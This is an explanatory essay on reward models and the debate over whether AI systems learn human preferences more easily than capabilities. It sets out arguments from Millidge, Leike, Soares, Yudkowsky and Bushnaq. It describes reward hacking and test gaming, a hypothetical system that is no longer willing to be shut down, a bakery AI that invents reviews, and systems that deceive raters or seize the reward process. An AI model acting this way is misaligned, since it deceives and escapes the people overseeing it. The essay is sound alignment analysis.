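# Are human preferences easier for AI to learn than capabilities? Reward models, the evidence and the implications

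## Reward models, capability learning and three meanings of "easier"

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Capability is how well a system can write, reason, program or plan, whatever the goal. Some researchers argue that AI systems learn human preferences more easily than capabilities, so alignment should keep pace with capabilities, or even advance faster, as systems grow stronger. Others reply that AI systems easily learn only a rough score that works in familiar cases, and that a strong system will find the cases where the score is wrong. Much of the argument concerns the reward model, a neural network that gives each output a single number. It learns from human judgements to predict which of two outputs people prefer. The policy is the system that produces those outputs.

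The method predates today's chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots by asking people to compare clips a second or two long. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a new behaviour such as a backflip. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) turned the technique into a research programme for alignment, in which one network learns the goal and another learns how to achieve it.

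### From comparisons to a score

A language model writes two answers to a prompt, such as a request to explain opportunity cost, and a person picks the better one without scoring either. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so it may not be good. Many thousands of these choices make up the training data. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard.

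The network that learns from these choices is usually a modified language model. A language model's last layer converts its internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers replace that layer with a small one that has a single output. The network then reads the prompt and a complete answer, and the new layer converts its internal state at the last token into one number, the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), with larger models generally performing better on new cases.

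The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is the exponential of a score, p = e^r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

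To fit the network, developers minimise the average of a loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When two answers' scores differ by 1 point, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. A 2-point gap raises this to 88%. The loss is small when the person preferred the higher-scoring answer, and it grows steadily with the gap when they preferred the other one.

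| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher answer | Loss if the person chose it | Loss if the person chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each pair has a weight in training of 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. A pair that the network already ranks correctly by 2 points has a weight of 0.12, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by 2 points has a weight of 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the network's mistakes and also on the raters' mistakes, because the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people keep making errors however obvious the comparison is.

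The Bradley-Terry model also assumes one scale for everybody. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is unreasonable when the data combine many raters, although it uses the model for most of its own analysis. Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer the shorter answer and 40% always prefer the longer. The best-fitting reward model has a score gap of about 0.4, which predicts the 60/40 split exactly but doesn't describe any individual rater. A population in which everyone leans slightly towards brevity would produce the same gap.

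### How the score steers a policy

The main use of the score is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three stages. Developers first train a pretrained model on example answers (about 10,000 for InstructGPT) until it responds to requests instead of merely continuing the text. Next they fit the reward model. In the last stage the policy answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm maximises

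average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over answers sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's current probability to its original probability. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For example, if a policy now gives only answers that once made up a tenth of its output, in the same relative proportions, its KL divergence from the starting point is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

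The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales so that the total is one. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by one point, the better-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. A one-point difference stood for a 73% preference, so a low β turns a moderate preference among raters into near certainty in the policy.

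There is a simpler way to use the same score. In best-of-N sampling, developers draw N answers from an unchanged model, score them all and keep the highest. No parameter moves, but the answers that survive follow a different distribution from the answers drawn, so KL divergence applies here too. The usual formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For N = 8,192 it gives 9.01 − 1.00, or about 8.0 nats. Drawing 512 times as many samples therefore adds only about six nats.

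Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which is a movement of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The bound is close when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition at moderate N, but one-word answers do not.

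Researchers use KL divergence to gauge optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a procedure has pushed on the score. This works for comparisons within one method but misleads across methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N to get comparable effects, so the same KL represents different amounts of pressure in the two methods. The paper explains that best-of-N searches close to the starting model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy left by the previous step. A policy can also drift in directions unrelated to the score, which raises the KL without changing the reward.

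### Verifiable rewards and capability learning

Some tasks don't need a learned reward model because a program can check the answer. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, and a few lines of code extract the final number from its response and award 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. Unit tests might check a programming task by running the code on inputs with known correct outputs. Rewards of this kind are called verifiable. An explanation of opportunity cost can't be checked this way, since clarity and helpfulness are matters of judgement, so a learned reward model has to score it.

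An exact check leaves a policy fewer flaws to exploit, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty partly for this reason. But a policy can still exploit an exact check if it covers only part of what the developer wanted. If the tests for a Fibonacci function cover only the inputs 0, 1 and 10, a program that just stores those three answers will pass.

Verifiable rewards matter to the comparison because they now drive a good part of capability learning, which means learning to produce good outputs or reach goals, whatever the goals are. Most of that learning happens in pretraining, when a model learns facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning on tasks adds to it. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training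 makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, used 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. The balance has since been shifting toward reinforcement learning, and by 2026, according to Lambert, single experimental runs in research on scaling it could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

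Preference learning and capability learning overlap, so the amount of training each needs can't be compared directly. Swamy and colleagues observe that the reward model and the policy usually have the same architecture, and often the same starting checkpoint and training data as well. A reward model can learn from tens of thousands of comparisons largely because pretraining has already taught it to tell a clear explanation from a muddled one. If that pretraining is counted, learning preferences seems to take about as much training as learning capabilities. Otherwise it seems to take very little, but only for a system that is already capable. Training on preferences in turn improves a model's abilities a little.

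### Three meanings of "easier"

Leike and colleagues based their programme on the assumptions that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They did not specify what "easier" means, which could be less labour, fewer insights, or something like lower difficulty in the formal sense used in complexity theory. In the argument over preferences and capabilities, "easier", or the looser phrase "easier to get right", covers at least three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

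One claim is that learning preferences takes less data, less computation or a smaller model than learning capabilities. The early experiments fit this claim well, since an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip that nobody knew how to specify by hand. Swamy and colleagues defend a version of it for language models. They argue that when checking an answer is simpler than producing one, a reward model is easier to learn than a good policy from the same preference data, even when both networks have the same architecture. But a discerning reward model may take more resources to train than a usable one. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs taken from votes on a public question-and-answer site, and their ability to spot deceptively flawed answers was still improving as data and model size grew.

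A different claim is that the reward model is accurate on new cases that resemble its training cases. The usual test is to hold back some pairs from training and count how often the network gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing gets 50%, and 100% is out of reach wherever people disagree. Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are used. Wang and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion parameters on 800,000 pairs from that same site and tested it on several outside benchmarks. It scored 84.4% on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and 62.8% on pairs judged by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models' answers. Even the held-back pairs are only a sample of what some model wrote at the time, and a later model will write other things.

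The most demanding claim is that a reward model's scores stay correct on the answers a capable policy produces when optimized against them. High accuracy on random pairs does not establish this. A reward model could rank 99% of answers perfectly but score the other 1%, say confident answers that cite an invented source, above all the rest. It would be right on about 98% of random pairs, which would be an outstanding result. But in best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of N answers, a bad answer would win whenever the sample contained one. The chance of that is about 15% with N = 16 and almost 100% with N = 8,192, where the sample would contain around 82 bad answers on average. The reward model is the same in both cases, but selecting from more answers makes the output more likely to come from the small region where the model is wrong.

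This is a special case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a network was trained on and those it is later used on. This case is awkward because the policy's own training produces the shift. Researchers call the learned score the proxy reward and the true quality it stands for the gold reward. Overoptimisation occurs when pushing the proxy reward higher makes the gold reward stall or fall. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem in 2017 and kept collecting new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed, which stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the proxy reward.

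Much of the dispute arises because people mean different things by "easier". Someone who cites small datasets and good held-out accuracy may be right that preferences are easy to learn, and someone else may also be right that reward models break when a strong system optimises against them. But the conclusion that alignment will keep pace with capability requires reward models to stay reliable under optimisation pressure, which grows as the policy becomes more capable. It also requires that a policy trained on a correct score ends up pursuing what the score measures, which no property of the score can establish.

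## The case that preferences are easier to learn than capabilities

The AI researcher Beren Millidge set out the optimistic view in a short essay in May 2024. He argued that learning to judge outcomes is easier than learning to bring them about, so an AI system's judgement should generalise further and more reliably to new situations than its abilities. He was answering the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. On that view, a system that starts out well-behaved improves quickly, but its grasp of what people want doesn't keep up, and it ends up pursuing a distorted version of its original goal.

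### The remark behind the argument

Millidge was reacting to one sentence in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a recipe for training chatbots with open data. Most open-source developers can't afford to have people compare answers throughout training, so the team trained a reward model on public collections of comparisons and used it in place of human raters. In each of three rounds, the policy generated several answers to each of 20,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy learned from those pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the policy's win rate was 10.2% before any preference training. Preference training on a fixed dataset gave 22.5%, and the three rounds gave 31.3%.

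It isn't obvious why this should work, because a reward model's labels contain no human judgement beyond the comparisons it learned from, and the policy could have learned from those comparisons directly. Dong and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that the reward model usually generalises better than the policy, so it can correctly rank new answers that the policy can't yet produce reliably. They also say the rounds might help because the new answers come from the current policy, so training covers the kinds of answer it now gives, which a fixed dataset may not contain.

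An overlapping team, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), had already suspected in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that the space of reward functions is less complex than the space of policies. Their mathematical model gives one way to make this precise. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer, so learning the reward means estimating d weights, however many answers are possible. Those weights and the starting model fully determine the ideal policy, but computing its probabilities means summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible for long text. However, this result depends on knowing the right features in advance, and in a real reward model a large network has to supply them.

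*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of getting a score for an answer from the same language model, trained on the same pairs with the same loss. The first adds a separate output layer that produces the score. The second calculates the score from the model's own probabilities, as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one. Earlier work had found that the first method usually ranks unseen answers more accurately. A natural explanation is that the second method is harder to learn, because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

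Razin and colleagues proved that this explanation fails. A policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the starting model gave a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained one could judge perfectly and still need about 45 million attempts to produce one. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The policy never wrote a valid route, but it ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly when used as a judge, compared with 98.0% for the version with a separate layer.

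The actual cause was that a policy's score depends heavily on the exact words of an answer, so raising the score of one answer can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. Across six language models, the separate layer did better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. When they moved from general requests to mathematics and code, the policy did about as well or better. So the advantage that Dong and colleagues conjectured seems real for familiar material in new wording but doubtful for new subject matter, where Millidge's conclusion also needs it to hold.

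### Millidge's five arguments

Millidge starts from the conjecture and gives five reasons of his own. He first notes that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the systems they guide, and sometimes consist of a single layer attached to a large pretrained model. Developers have never put serious effort into training them. If such a small addition works, what it learns is probably simple. He adds that language models already judge ethical situations in ways that aren't obviously worse than people do, as one would expect given that their training text is full of human judgements.

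Millidge then argues that a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will mostly do fine. It will miss some opportunities, but Millidge considers that a sensible tradeoff because a powerful AI shouldn't experiment much with values. A similar assumption doesn't help when the system is unsure how to achieve something. An agent that doesn't know which of ten plans will work gains nothing by assuming that all ten will fail, so it has to explore. Caution about value also has a drawback, though. Xiong and colleagues point out that a policy that simply maximises a safety score tends to stop answering at all. Assuming that uncertain outcomes are bad also works only if the system can tell when it is unsure.

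The argument from complexity is that judging is simpler than generating. Checking a proof generally takes less work than finding one, and Millidge thinks alignment and capabilities differ, to some extent, in the same way. People can usually tell whether an imagined situation would be good, but finding a way to bring it about is much harder.

His remaining arguments are about people. He claims that almost all human problems come from not knowing what one wants or from being unable to achieve it, and very few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Far more people can criticise a film or a government than could make or run a better one. Children, too, know what they want and notice when things go wrong long before they can do much about either.

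Millidge concludes that a model learning about the world in general needs almost no extra training to learn human values, because people write about them so much. He thinks learning to act coherently over long periods in a complicated environment is much harder. In 2024 he cited AI agents' poor performance at this as evidence, but agents have improved a great deal since then, so that part of his evidence is weaker now.

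Millidge doesn't claim that alignment is solved. He leaves open which values an AI should have and how to combine those of many people. He says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that learns partly by trial and error, rather than one that plans explicitly towards a stated goal. He also accepts that a reward model may have adversarial inputs, meaning policy outputs that score highly because they exploit its errors. A policy could find them if it optimised directly against the reward model without regularisation (a penalty such as the KL term) and had much greater representational power than the reward model, a gap he says is typical of current systems.

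That last concession is in tension with his argument from size. He treats the pairing of a small reward model with a large policy as evidence that preferences are easy to learn, but the same size gap makes the reward model easier to exploit. Developers can narrow the gap by building larger reward models, but then they can no longer cite the models' small size as evidence that preferences are easy to learn.

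### Values that arrive with the language model

Two years earlier, Jan Leike, then a team lead at OpenAI, had made a related case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). He begins with a change in how researchers expected powerful AI to arrive. A few years before, the likely route had seemed to be training agents from scratch in games, where they would learn to survive and win. Such agents would know very little about people. Their developers would have had to write down a suitable goal and also teach them what human society is and what people care about.

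Large language models, by contrast, "come preloaded" with much of that knowledge, including detailed knowledge of human preferences. Before further training, they also aren't agents with goals of their own, and Leike found them surprisingly easy to train to behave better. On this account, human feedback mostly selects and strengthens what the model has already learned, which would explain why Millidge's small output layer could work.

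Leike cautioned that AI systems weren't yet smarter than people, so nobody had faced the real problem, and success in the easy version doesn't guarantee success in the hard one. He also warned that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, someone can plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know about this would approve the code. His immediate aim was only a system aligned well enough to help with alignment research, not one that people could trust with everything.

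### What InstructGPT showed

Leike's most striking evidence came from InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training on human feedback therefore improved ratings more than making the model over 100 times larger did. Leike took this as a sign that language models contain a good deal of usable alignment that isn't very hard to reach.

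Leike put the human feedback at about 50,000 comparisons. The paper lists 33,207 prompts for training the reward model and 17,887 for validating it, about 51,000 in total, so his figure probably counts prompts. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. Four answers give six pairs and nine give 36, so the training set contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. Because many of those pairs share an answer, they carry less information than the same number of independent pairs would. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern) after a single pass. The amount of human work was still small by the standards of language models, and Leike noted that people could have labelled by hand all of the roughly 300,000 answers that the policy wrote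 during reinforcement learning.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, about one twenty-ninth as many as the largest policy. This ratio was an engineering compromise, so it is weak evidence for Millidge's argument from size. Ouyang and colleagues report that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could potentially have predicted preferences better, but they chose the smaller one because training the large one was sometimes unstable and running it would have taken far more compute. They also used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, including one with only 1.3 billion parameters.

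Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Training the largest policy on example answers took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60, so together they used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. These figures show that aligning a pretrained model took little compute in 2022, by the raters' standard of alignment. But they measure the compute used to train the policy to produce preferred answers, so they don't show that learning to judge answers took less compute than learning to write them.

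The best evidence for Millidge's side may be that the reward model predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater's choices did. Raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied none agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. To test whether reward models generalise to new people, the team divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy.

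The published averages are not enough to determine how much the reward model could still have improved, because that depends on how disagreement was spread across the pairs. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on all the others, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that no model could predict a rater's choice more than 72.6% of the time, and the reward model had learned almost everything it could. If every pair instead divided the raters about 84 to 16, two raters would still agree about 73% of the time, but a model that always chose the majority's preference would be right 84% of the time, 11 points above the reward model's accuracy.

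InstructGPT also generalised beyond its training data. More than 96% of that data was in English and little of it concerned code, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs. Some habits generalised too far. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters had rewarded humility, as their instructions encouraged, and that the reward model therefore learned to favour hedging. If they are right, the reward model generalised a slightly wrong version of what the raters meant.

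### What the size of a reward model measures

The argument from size has a more serious problem than InstructGPT's compromises. When developers build a reward model on a language model with 8 billion parameters, the new output layer may have only a few thousand weights. But that layer just takes a weighted sum of features computed by the other 8 billion parameters, which training normally adjusts too. A language model also predicts its next token with a single layer on top of the same kind of network, and that doesn't make writing a proof easy. The small layer does suggest that a pretrained network already represents much of what it needs to rank answers, which supports Leike. But it can't show that preferences are easier to learn than capabilities, because both build on pretraining.

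There is also some evidence that a bare scoring layer is the wrong design for unfamiliar cases. *GRAM* (2025) compared reward models that output a score with generative ones, which give their verdict as text. The scoring models did better on test data that resembled the training data, and the generative ones did better on data that didn't. The paper's explanation is that a powerful language model overfits easily when it only has to learn to map an answer to a number. If so, Millidge's "tacked-on" component works less well on unfamiliar cases, which are the ones his conclusion is about.

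Reward models are no longer always small, either. The reward model and the policy in *RLHF Workflow* both have 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained reward models of up to 72 billion. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of the policy and the reward model separately. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, with generative reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. A larger model, trained on Reddit users' votes, then rated the stories on an Elo scale.

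| Judge (billions of parameters) | Policy (billions of parameters) | Average Elo of the five best checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1467 |
| 8 | 4 | 1513 |
| 14 | 4 | 1630 |
| 4 | 8 | 1645 |

The judges in these runs gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning. The stories kept improving as the judge grew to more than three times the size of the policy, and enlarging the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters helped nearly as much as doubling the policy. Across all the matched runs with such judges, each doubling of the policy was associated with a gain of about 176 points, and each doubling of the judge with a gain of about 136. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small judge is normally enough. Raychev and colleagues caution that parameter counts don't establish whether judging or generating is harder in general. Their final rater is also a learned model, which agreed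 with 79% of held-out Reddit preferences.

Other results favour small reward models. Dong and colleagues cite one with 0.4 billion parameters whose labels helped produce a chatbot with a 26.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter policy against each of several reward models. A reward model with 1.8 billion parameters produced a better policy than one with 72 billion on six of seven benchmarks, but the two were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Using the smaller model's training method, increasing the reward model to 7 billion parameters improved the policy on all seven benchmarks and raised its AlpacaEval score from 50 to 72.

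So a small reward model can beat a much larger one, though a larger one can still be worth having. Neither result measures how hard preferences are to learn. A better test would keep the pretrained model and the data fixed and measure how much further training each task needs to reach a comparable standard. But there is no agreed way to decide what accuracy in ranking stories is comparable to a given quality in writing them.

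### How well people judge outcomes

Children have clear wants before they have much competence, but most of those wants, such as avoiding hunger and pain, are innate and not learned from evidence. A reward model has no innate wants to start from and must infer what people want from the choices they make. The fact that children have wants early is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to learn someone else's. Having clear wants also doesn't imply good judgment. Parents overrule a three-year-old who is certain that she wants sweets and doesn't want a vaccination.

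Adults judge better, mainly when the results are quick and visible. Leike observes that comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one, and that buyers can assess even vague qualities such as how a phone feels in the hand. He contrasts this with nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or even the ingredients that their sellers claim. Checking a supplement takes laboratory equipment, so buyers rely mostly on how they feel. They mistake bad results for good ones, and sellers profit by filling the market with poor products.

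Millidge's tally of human problems probably undercounts such cases, because people who mistake a bad situation for a good one don't count it as a problem until they find out. One of his two main causes of trouble, not knowing what one wants, also looks like a failure of judgement. He could reply that people who can't describe what they want in advance often recognise it when they see it, and that this recognition is enough to train a reward model. That is a fair answer for a choice between two short essays, but it is less convincing for a choice between two careers or two laws, where nobody sees both outcomes side by side.

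These mistakes don't make preferences harder to learn, but they can matter depending on what the reward model is for. If buyers reliably choose the supplement with the boldest label, a reward model can easily learn this and score well on held-out choices. But the score may not measure what is good for people, and the usual accuracy test won't reveal this because it compares the model with the same mistaken choices. Ouyang and colleagues raise a related worry about who supplies the preferences. A company might want a chatbot that maximises the time people spend on its platform. Its users may not want this, and the raters who compare the chatbot's answers can't see how the company will use them.

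Mistakes of judgement also do more harm when a more capable system acts on them. If Millidge is right that people are much better at judging outcomes than at bringing them about, their limited ability to get what they want has given them some protection from these mistakes. Someone who wants the wrong thing usually gets only part of it, slowly, and has time to notice and change course. A capable policy trained on that person's preferences could deliver all of it before they notice.

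## The case that capabilities generalise further than alignment

The claim Millidge was answering comes mainly from Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They accept that alignment may look easy in weaker systems, but they doubt that good behaviour will last once a system can do things nobody trained it to do.

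### Soares's sharp left turn

Soares (2022) set out this view in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that some team will eventually train a system that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He calls this transition a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's alignment will fail as its capabilities increase sharply.

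His historical example is the human species. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an individual's genes spread. It produced people who eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. When people worked out how reproduction works, they didn't start doing either for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing. Their abilities, meanwhile, took them to the Moon, even though their ancestors had never been selected for rocket engineering.

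Soares then imagines a company called OpenMind. It trains systems in many games and simulations to pursue goals that its staff describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities spread to new domains. It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as OpenMind trained it to, because accurate thinking is useful everywhere. But it is no longer willing to be shut down, because a system that is switched off can't achieve whatever it is pursuing.

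Soares explains the difference by comparing good thinking to a well that systems slide into. Systems learn the same lessons about reasoning and planning from many different tasks, much as people learn the same arithmetic from adding up apples or sheep. But skill at planning doesn't determine what a system plans for. Soares calls the goal a free parameter, and he sees nothing comparable pulling it towards what the developers wanted.

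Soares admits that he is summarising his position more than arguing for it, and the summary has a gap. If training gives a system the right goals, becoming better at planning needn't change them, even if those goals are a free parameter. His conclusion therefore also depends on training having set the goals slightly wrong, or on the system's later development changing them.

### Why the world corrects beliefs but not values

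Yudkowsky addresses the first possibility in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect the first very powerful AI to be catastrophic. He argues that reality "hits back" when a system makes a wrong prediction, and training can then fix whatever produced the error. Nothing similar happens when a system has values that fit its training cases but are wrong elsewhere.

Suppose an AI system runs a bakery. Let U be the number of satisfied customers each day and V the number of five-star reviews. During training, every satisfied customer leaves one five-star review, nobody else does, and the system cannot post reviews itself. The system has two options in training and gains two more only later.

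| Option | Satisfied customers (U) | Five-star reviews (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe (in training) | 100 | 100 |
| Cheaper flour (in training) | 80 | 80 |
| Better oven (new) | 130 | 130 |
| Usual recipe plus invented reviews (new) | 100 | 5,000 |

A system that values U and a system that values V make the same choices in training and earn the same reward, so more training of this kind can't separate them. Once the system learns to open online accounts, it buys the oven if it values U and invents reviews if it values V. The system that values V counts the invented reviews as a great success, so it has no reason to reconsider.

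Suppose the system also believes that flour keeps for ten years. During training the bakery always used its flour within a month, so this belief also fitted every case. The first time the system bakes with very old flour, the bread is bad. The bakery then has fewer satisfied customers and gets fewer reviews from them, so the system has a reason to correct its belief whether it values U or V.

The developers could add a training case in which the system invents reviews and gets a low reward. That would rule out V, but not a value function that counts every review an inspector would accept as real. Yudkowsky says there are "unbounded degrees of freedom" in the choice of values, so each new case removes some wrong answers and leaves others. People also had to think of the case and supply the correction themselves.

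Yudkowsky considers human feedback an unreliable way to correct AI systems. Raters make systematic errors, so a system that predicts their ratings perfectly has learned the errors too. A capable enough system can also earn a high reward by deceiving the raters or taking control of the reward process. And developers can't collect training data on the most dangerous situations, such as when a system really could overpower its operators, because even one failure would be unacceptable.

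He adds that good reasoning has a fairly simple underlying structure, but that alignment has no simple core for training to find, and that some of the behaviour developers want conflicts with good reasoning. He compares training a capable system to accept shutdown with teaching it arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on familiar problems, but he expects it to fail on new ones.

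The asymmetry is real, but it is a matter of degree. A system can hold a false belief about distant galaxies forever if nothing it does depends on them. And people do correct values when they can see the results and retrain the system, as the bakery's owner would on discovering the invented reviews. The example assumes that U and V are equally easy to learn. If pretraining on human text makes satisfied customers a much more natural goal than reviews, the system may learn U, though whether a model's knowledge of human values helps in this way is itself disputed. A commenter on Ramana Kumar's *Will capabilities generalise more?* (2022), a collection of arguments about the claim, says the problem comes down to finding a feedback signal for alignment. Human approval is easy to collect, but the commenter expects it to fail under enough optimisation pressure.

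### What the training loss favours

Yudkowsky's argument concerns values that do equally well in training. More recently, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued in *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* (2026) that the right values may do worse in training than others. He starts by observing that a training environment is never quite what its designers think it is. Labels contain mistakes, software has bugs, and the policy can use strategies that nobody considered.

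Models can still gain general capability when their designers make mistakes, because general capability lowers almost any training loss. If an engineer means to train a model on weather records but accidentally loads Spanish Wikipedia, the model still learns something useful. Even cheating a good checker requires a policy to become more capable. But when designers try to teach values, their mistakes become part of what training rewards. Suppose that raters make 1,000 comparisons and in 30 of them choose a flattering answer over a more honest one. Training then favours the goal of pleasing the raters over the goal of being honest, because a policy with the first goal can match every choice, while a policy with the second will differ on 30.

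Bushnaq thinks that good values could also be a handicap. A policy with human-like empathy might spend computation wondering whether solving millions of calculus problems is the best use of its time. It would then lose out to a policy with a stranger goal that just solves them. He doesn't measure this effect, and it could be very small. A policy that cares about people might work just as hard at the calculus if it understood that the practice would make it more useful to them.

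Bushnaq's other argument is about what happens after training. Suppose a model has picked up a false rule that answers involving logarithms usually start with the digit 2. When it uses the rule to model a suspension bridge, the results don't make sense, so it looks for the error and learns to distrust the rule. Another model might learn to value both being nice and making people depend on it. It may notice the second desire, but whether it tries to remove that desire depends on its other desires, and it might equally decide to drop the niceness. A desire to have the values its trainers intended would solve the problem, but Bushnaq points out that the trainers would first have to instil that desire firmly enough to override the others.

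This kind of self-correction needs visible failures. Engineers can quickly find errors in a model of a bridge, but it takes decades to check a forecast of what a law will do in thirty years. So the advantage for capabilities should be largest in fields such as programming and engineering, where feedback is fast, and much smaller in fields such as politics. That is only partly reassuring, since a system could become very powerful through programming and engineering alone.

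An uncorrected flaw in a system's values also won't necessarily grow, and a small, stable flaw might do little harm. In a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Westover and Khandelwal suggest one way things could get worse. They liken drift in an AI system to a tiny extra incentive towards misalignment. They argue that drift might eventually find the gaps in any fixed measure of alignment, just as reinforcement learning finds the flaws in a fixed reward model. But they call the argument suspiciously general and consider that it may be wrong.

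### Byrnes's loop

Steven Byrnes (2025) reviews both sides of the argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and ends up mostly pessimistic. He explains that a system's situation might change a lot after training because of a loop of generating ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and building further ideas on those.

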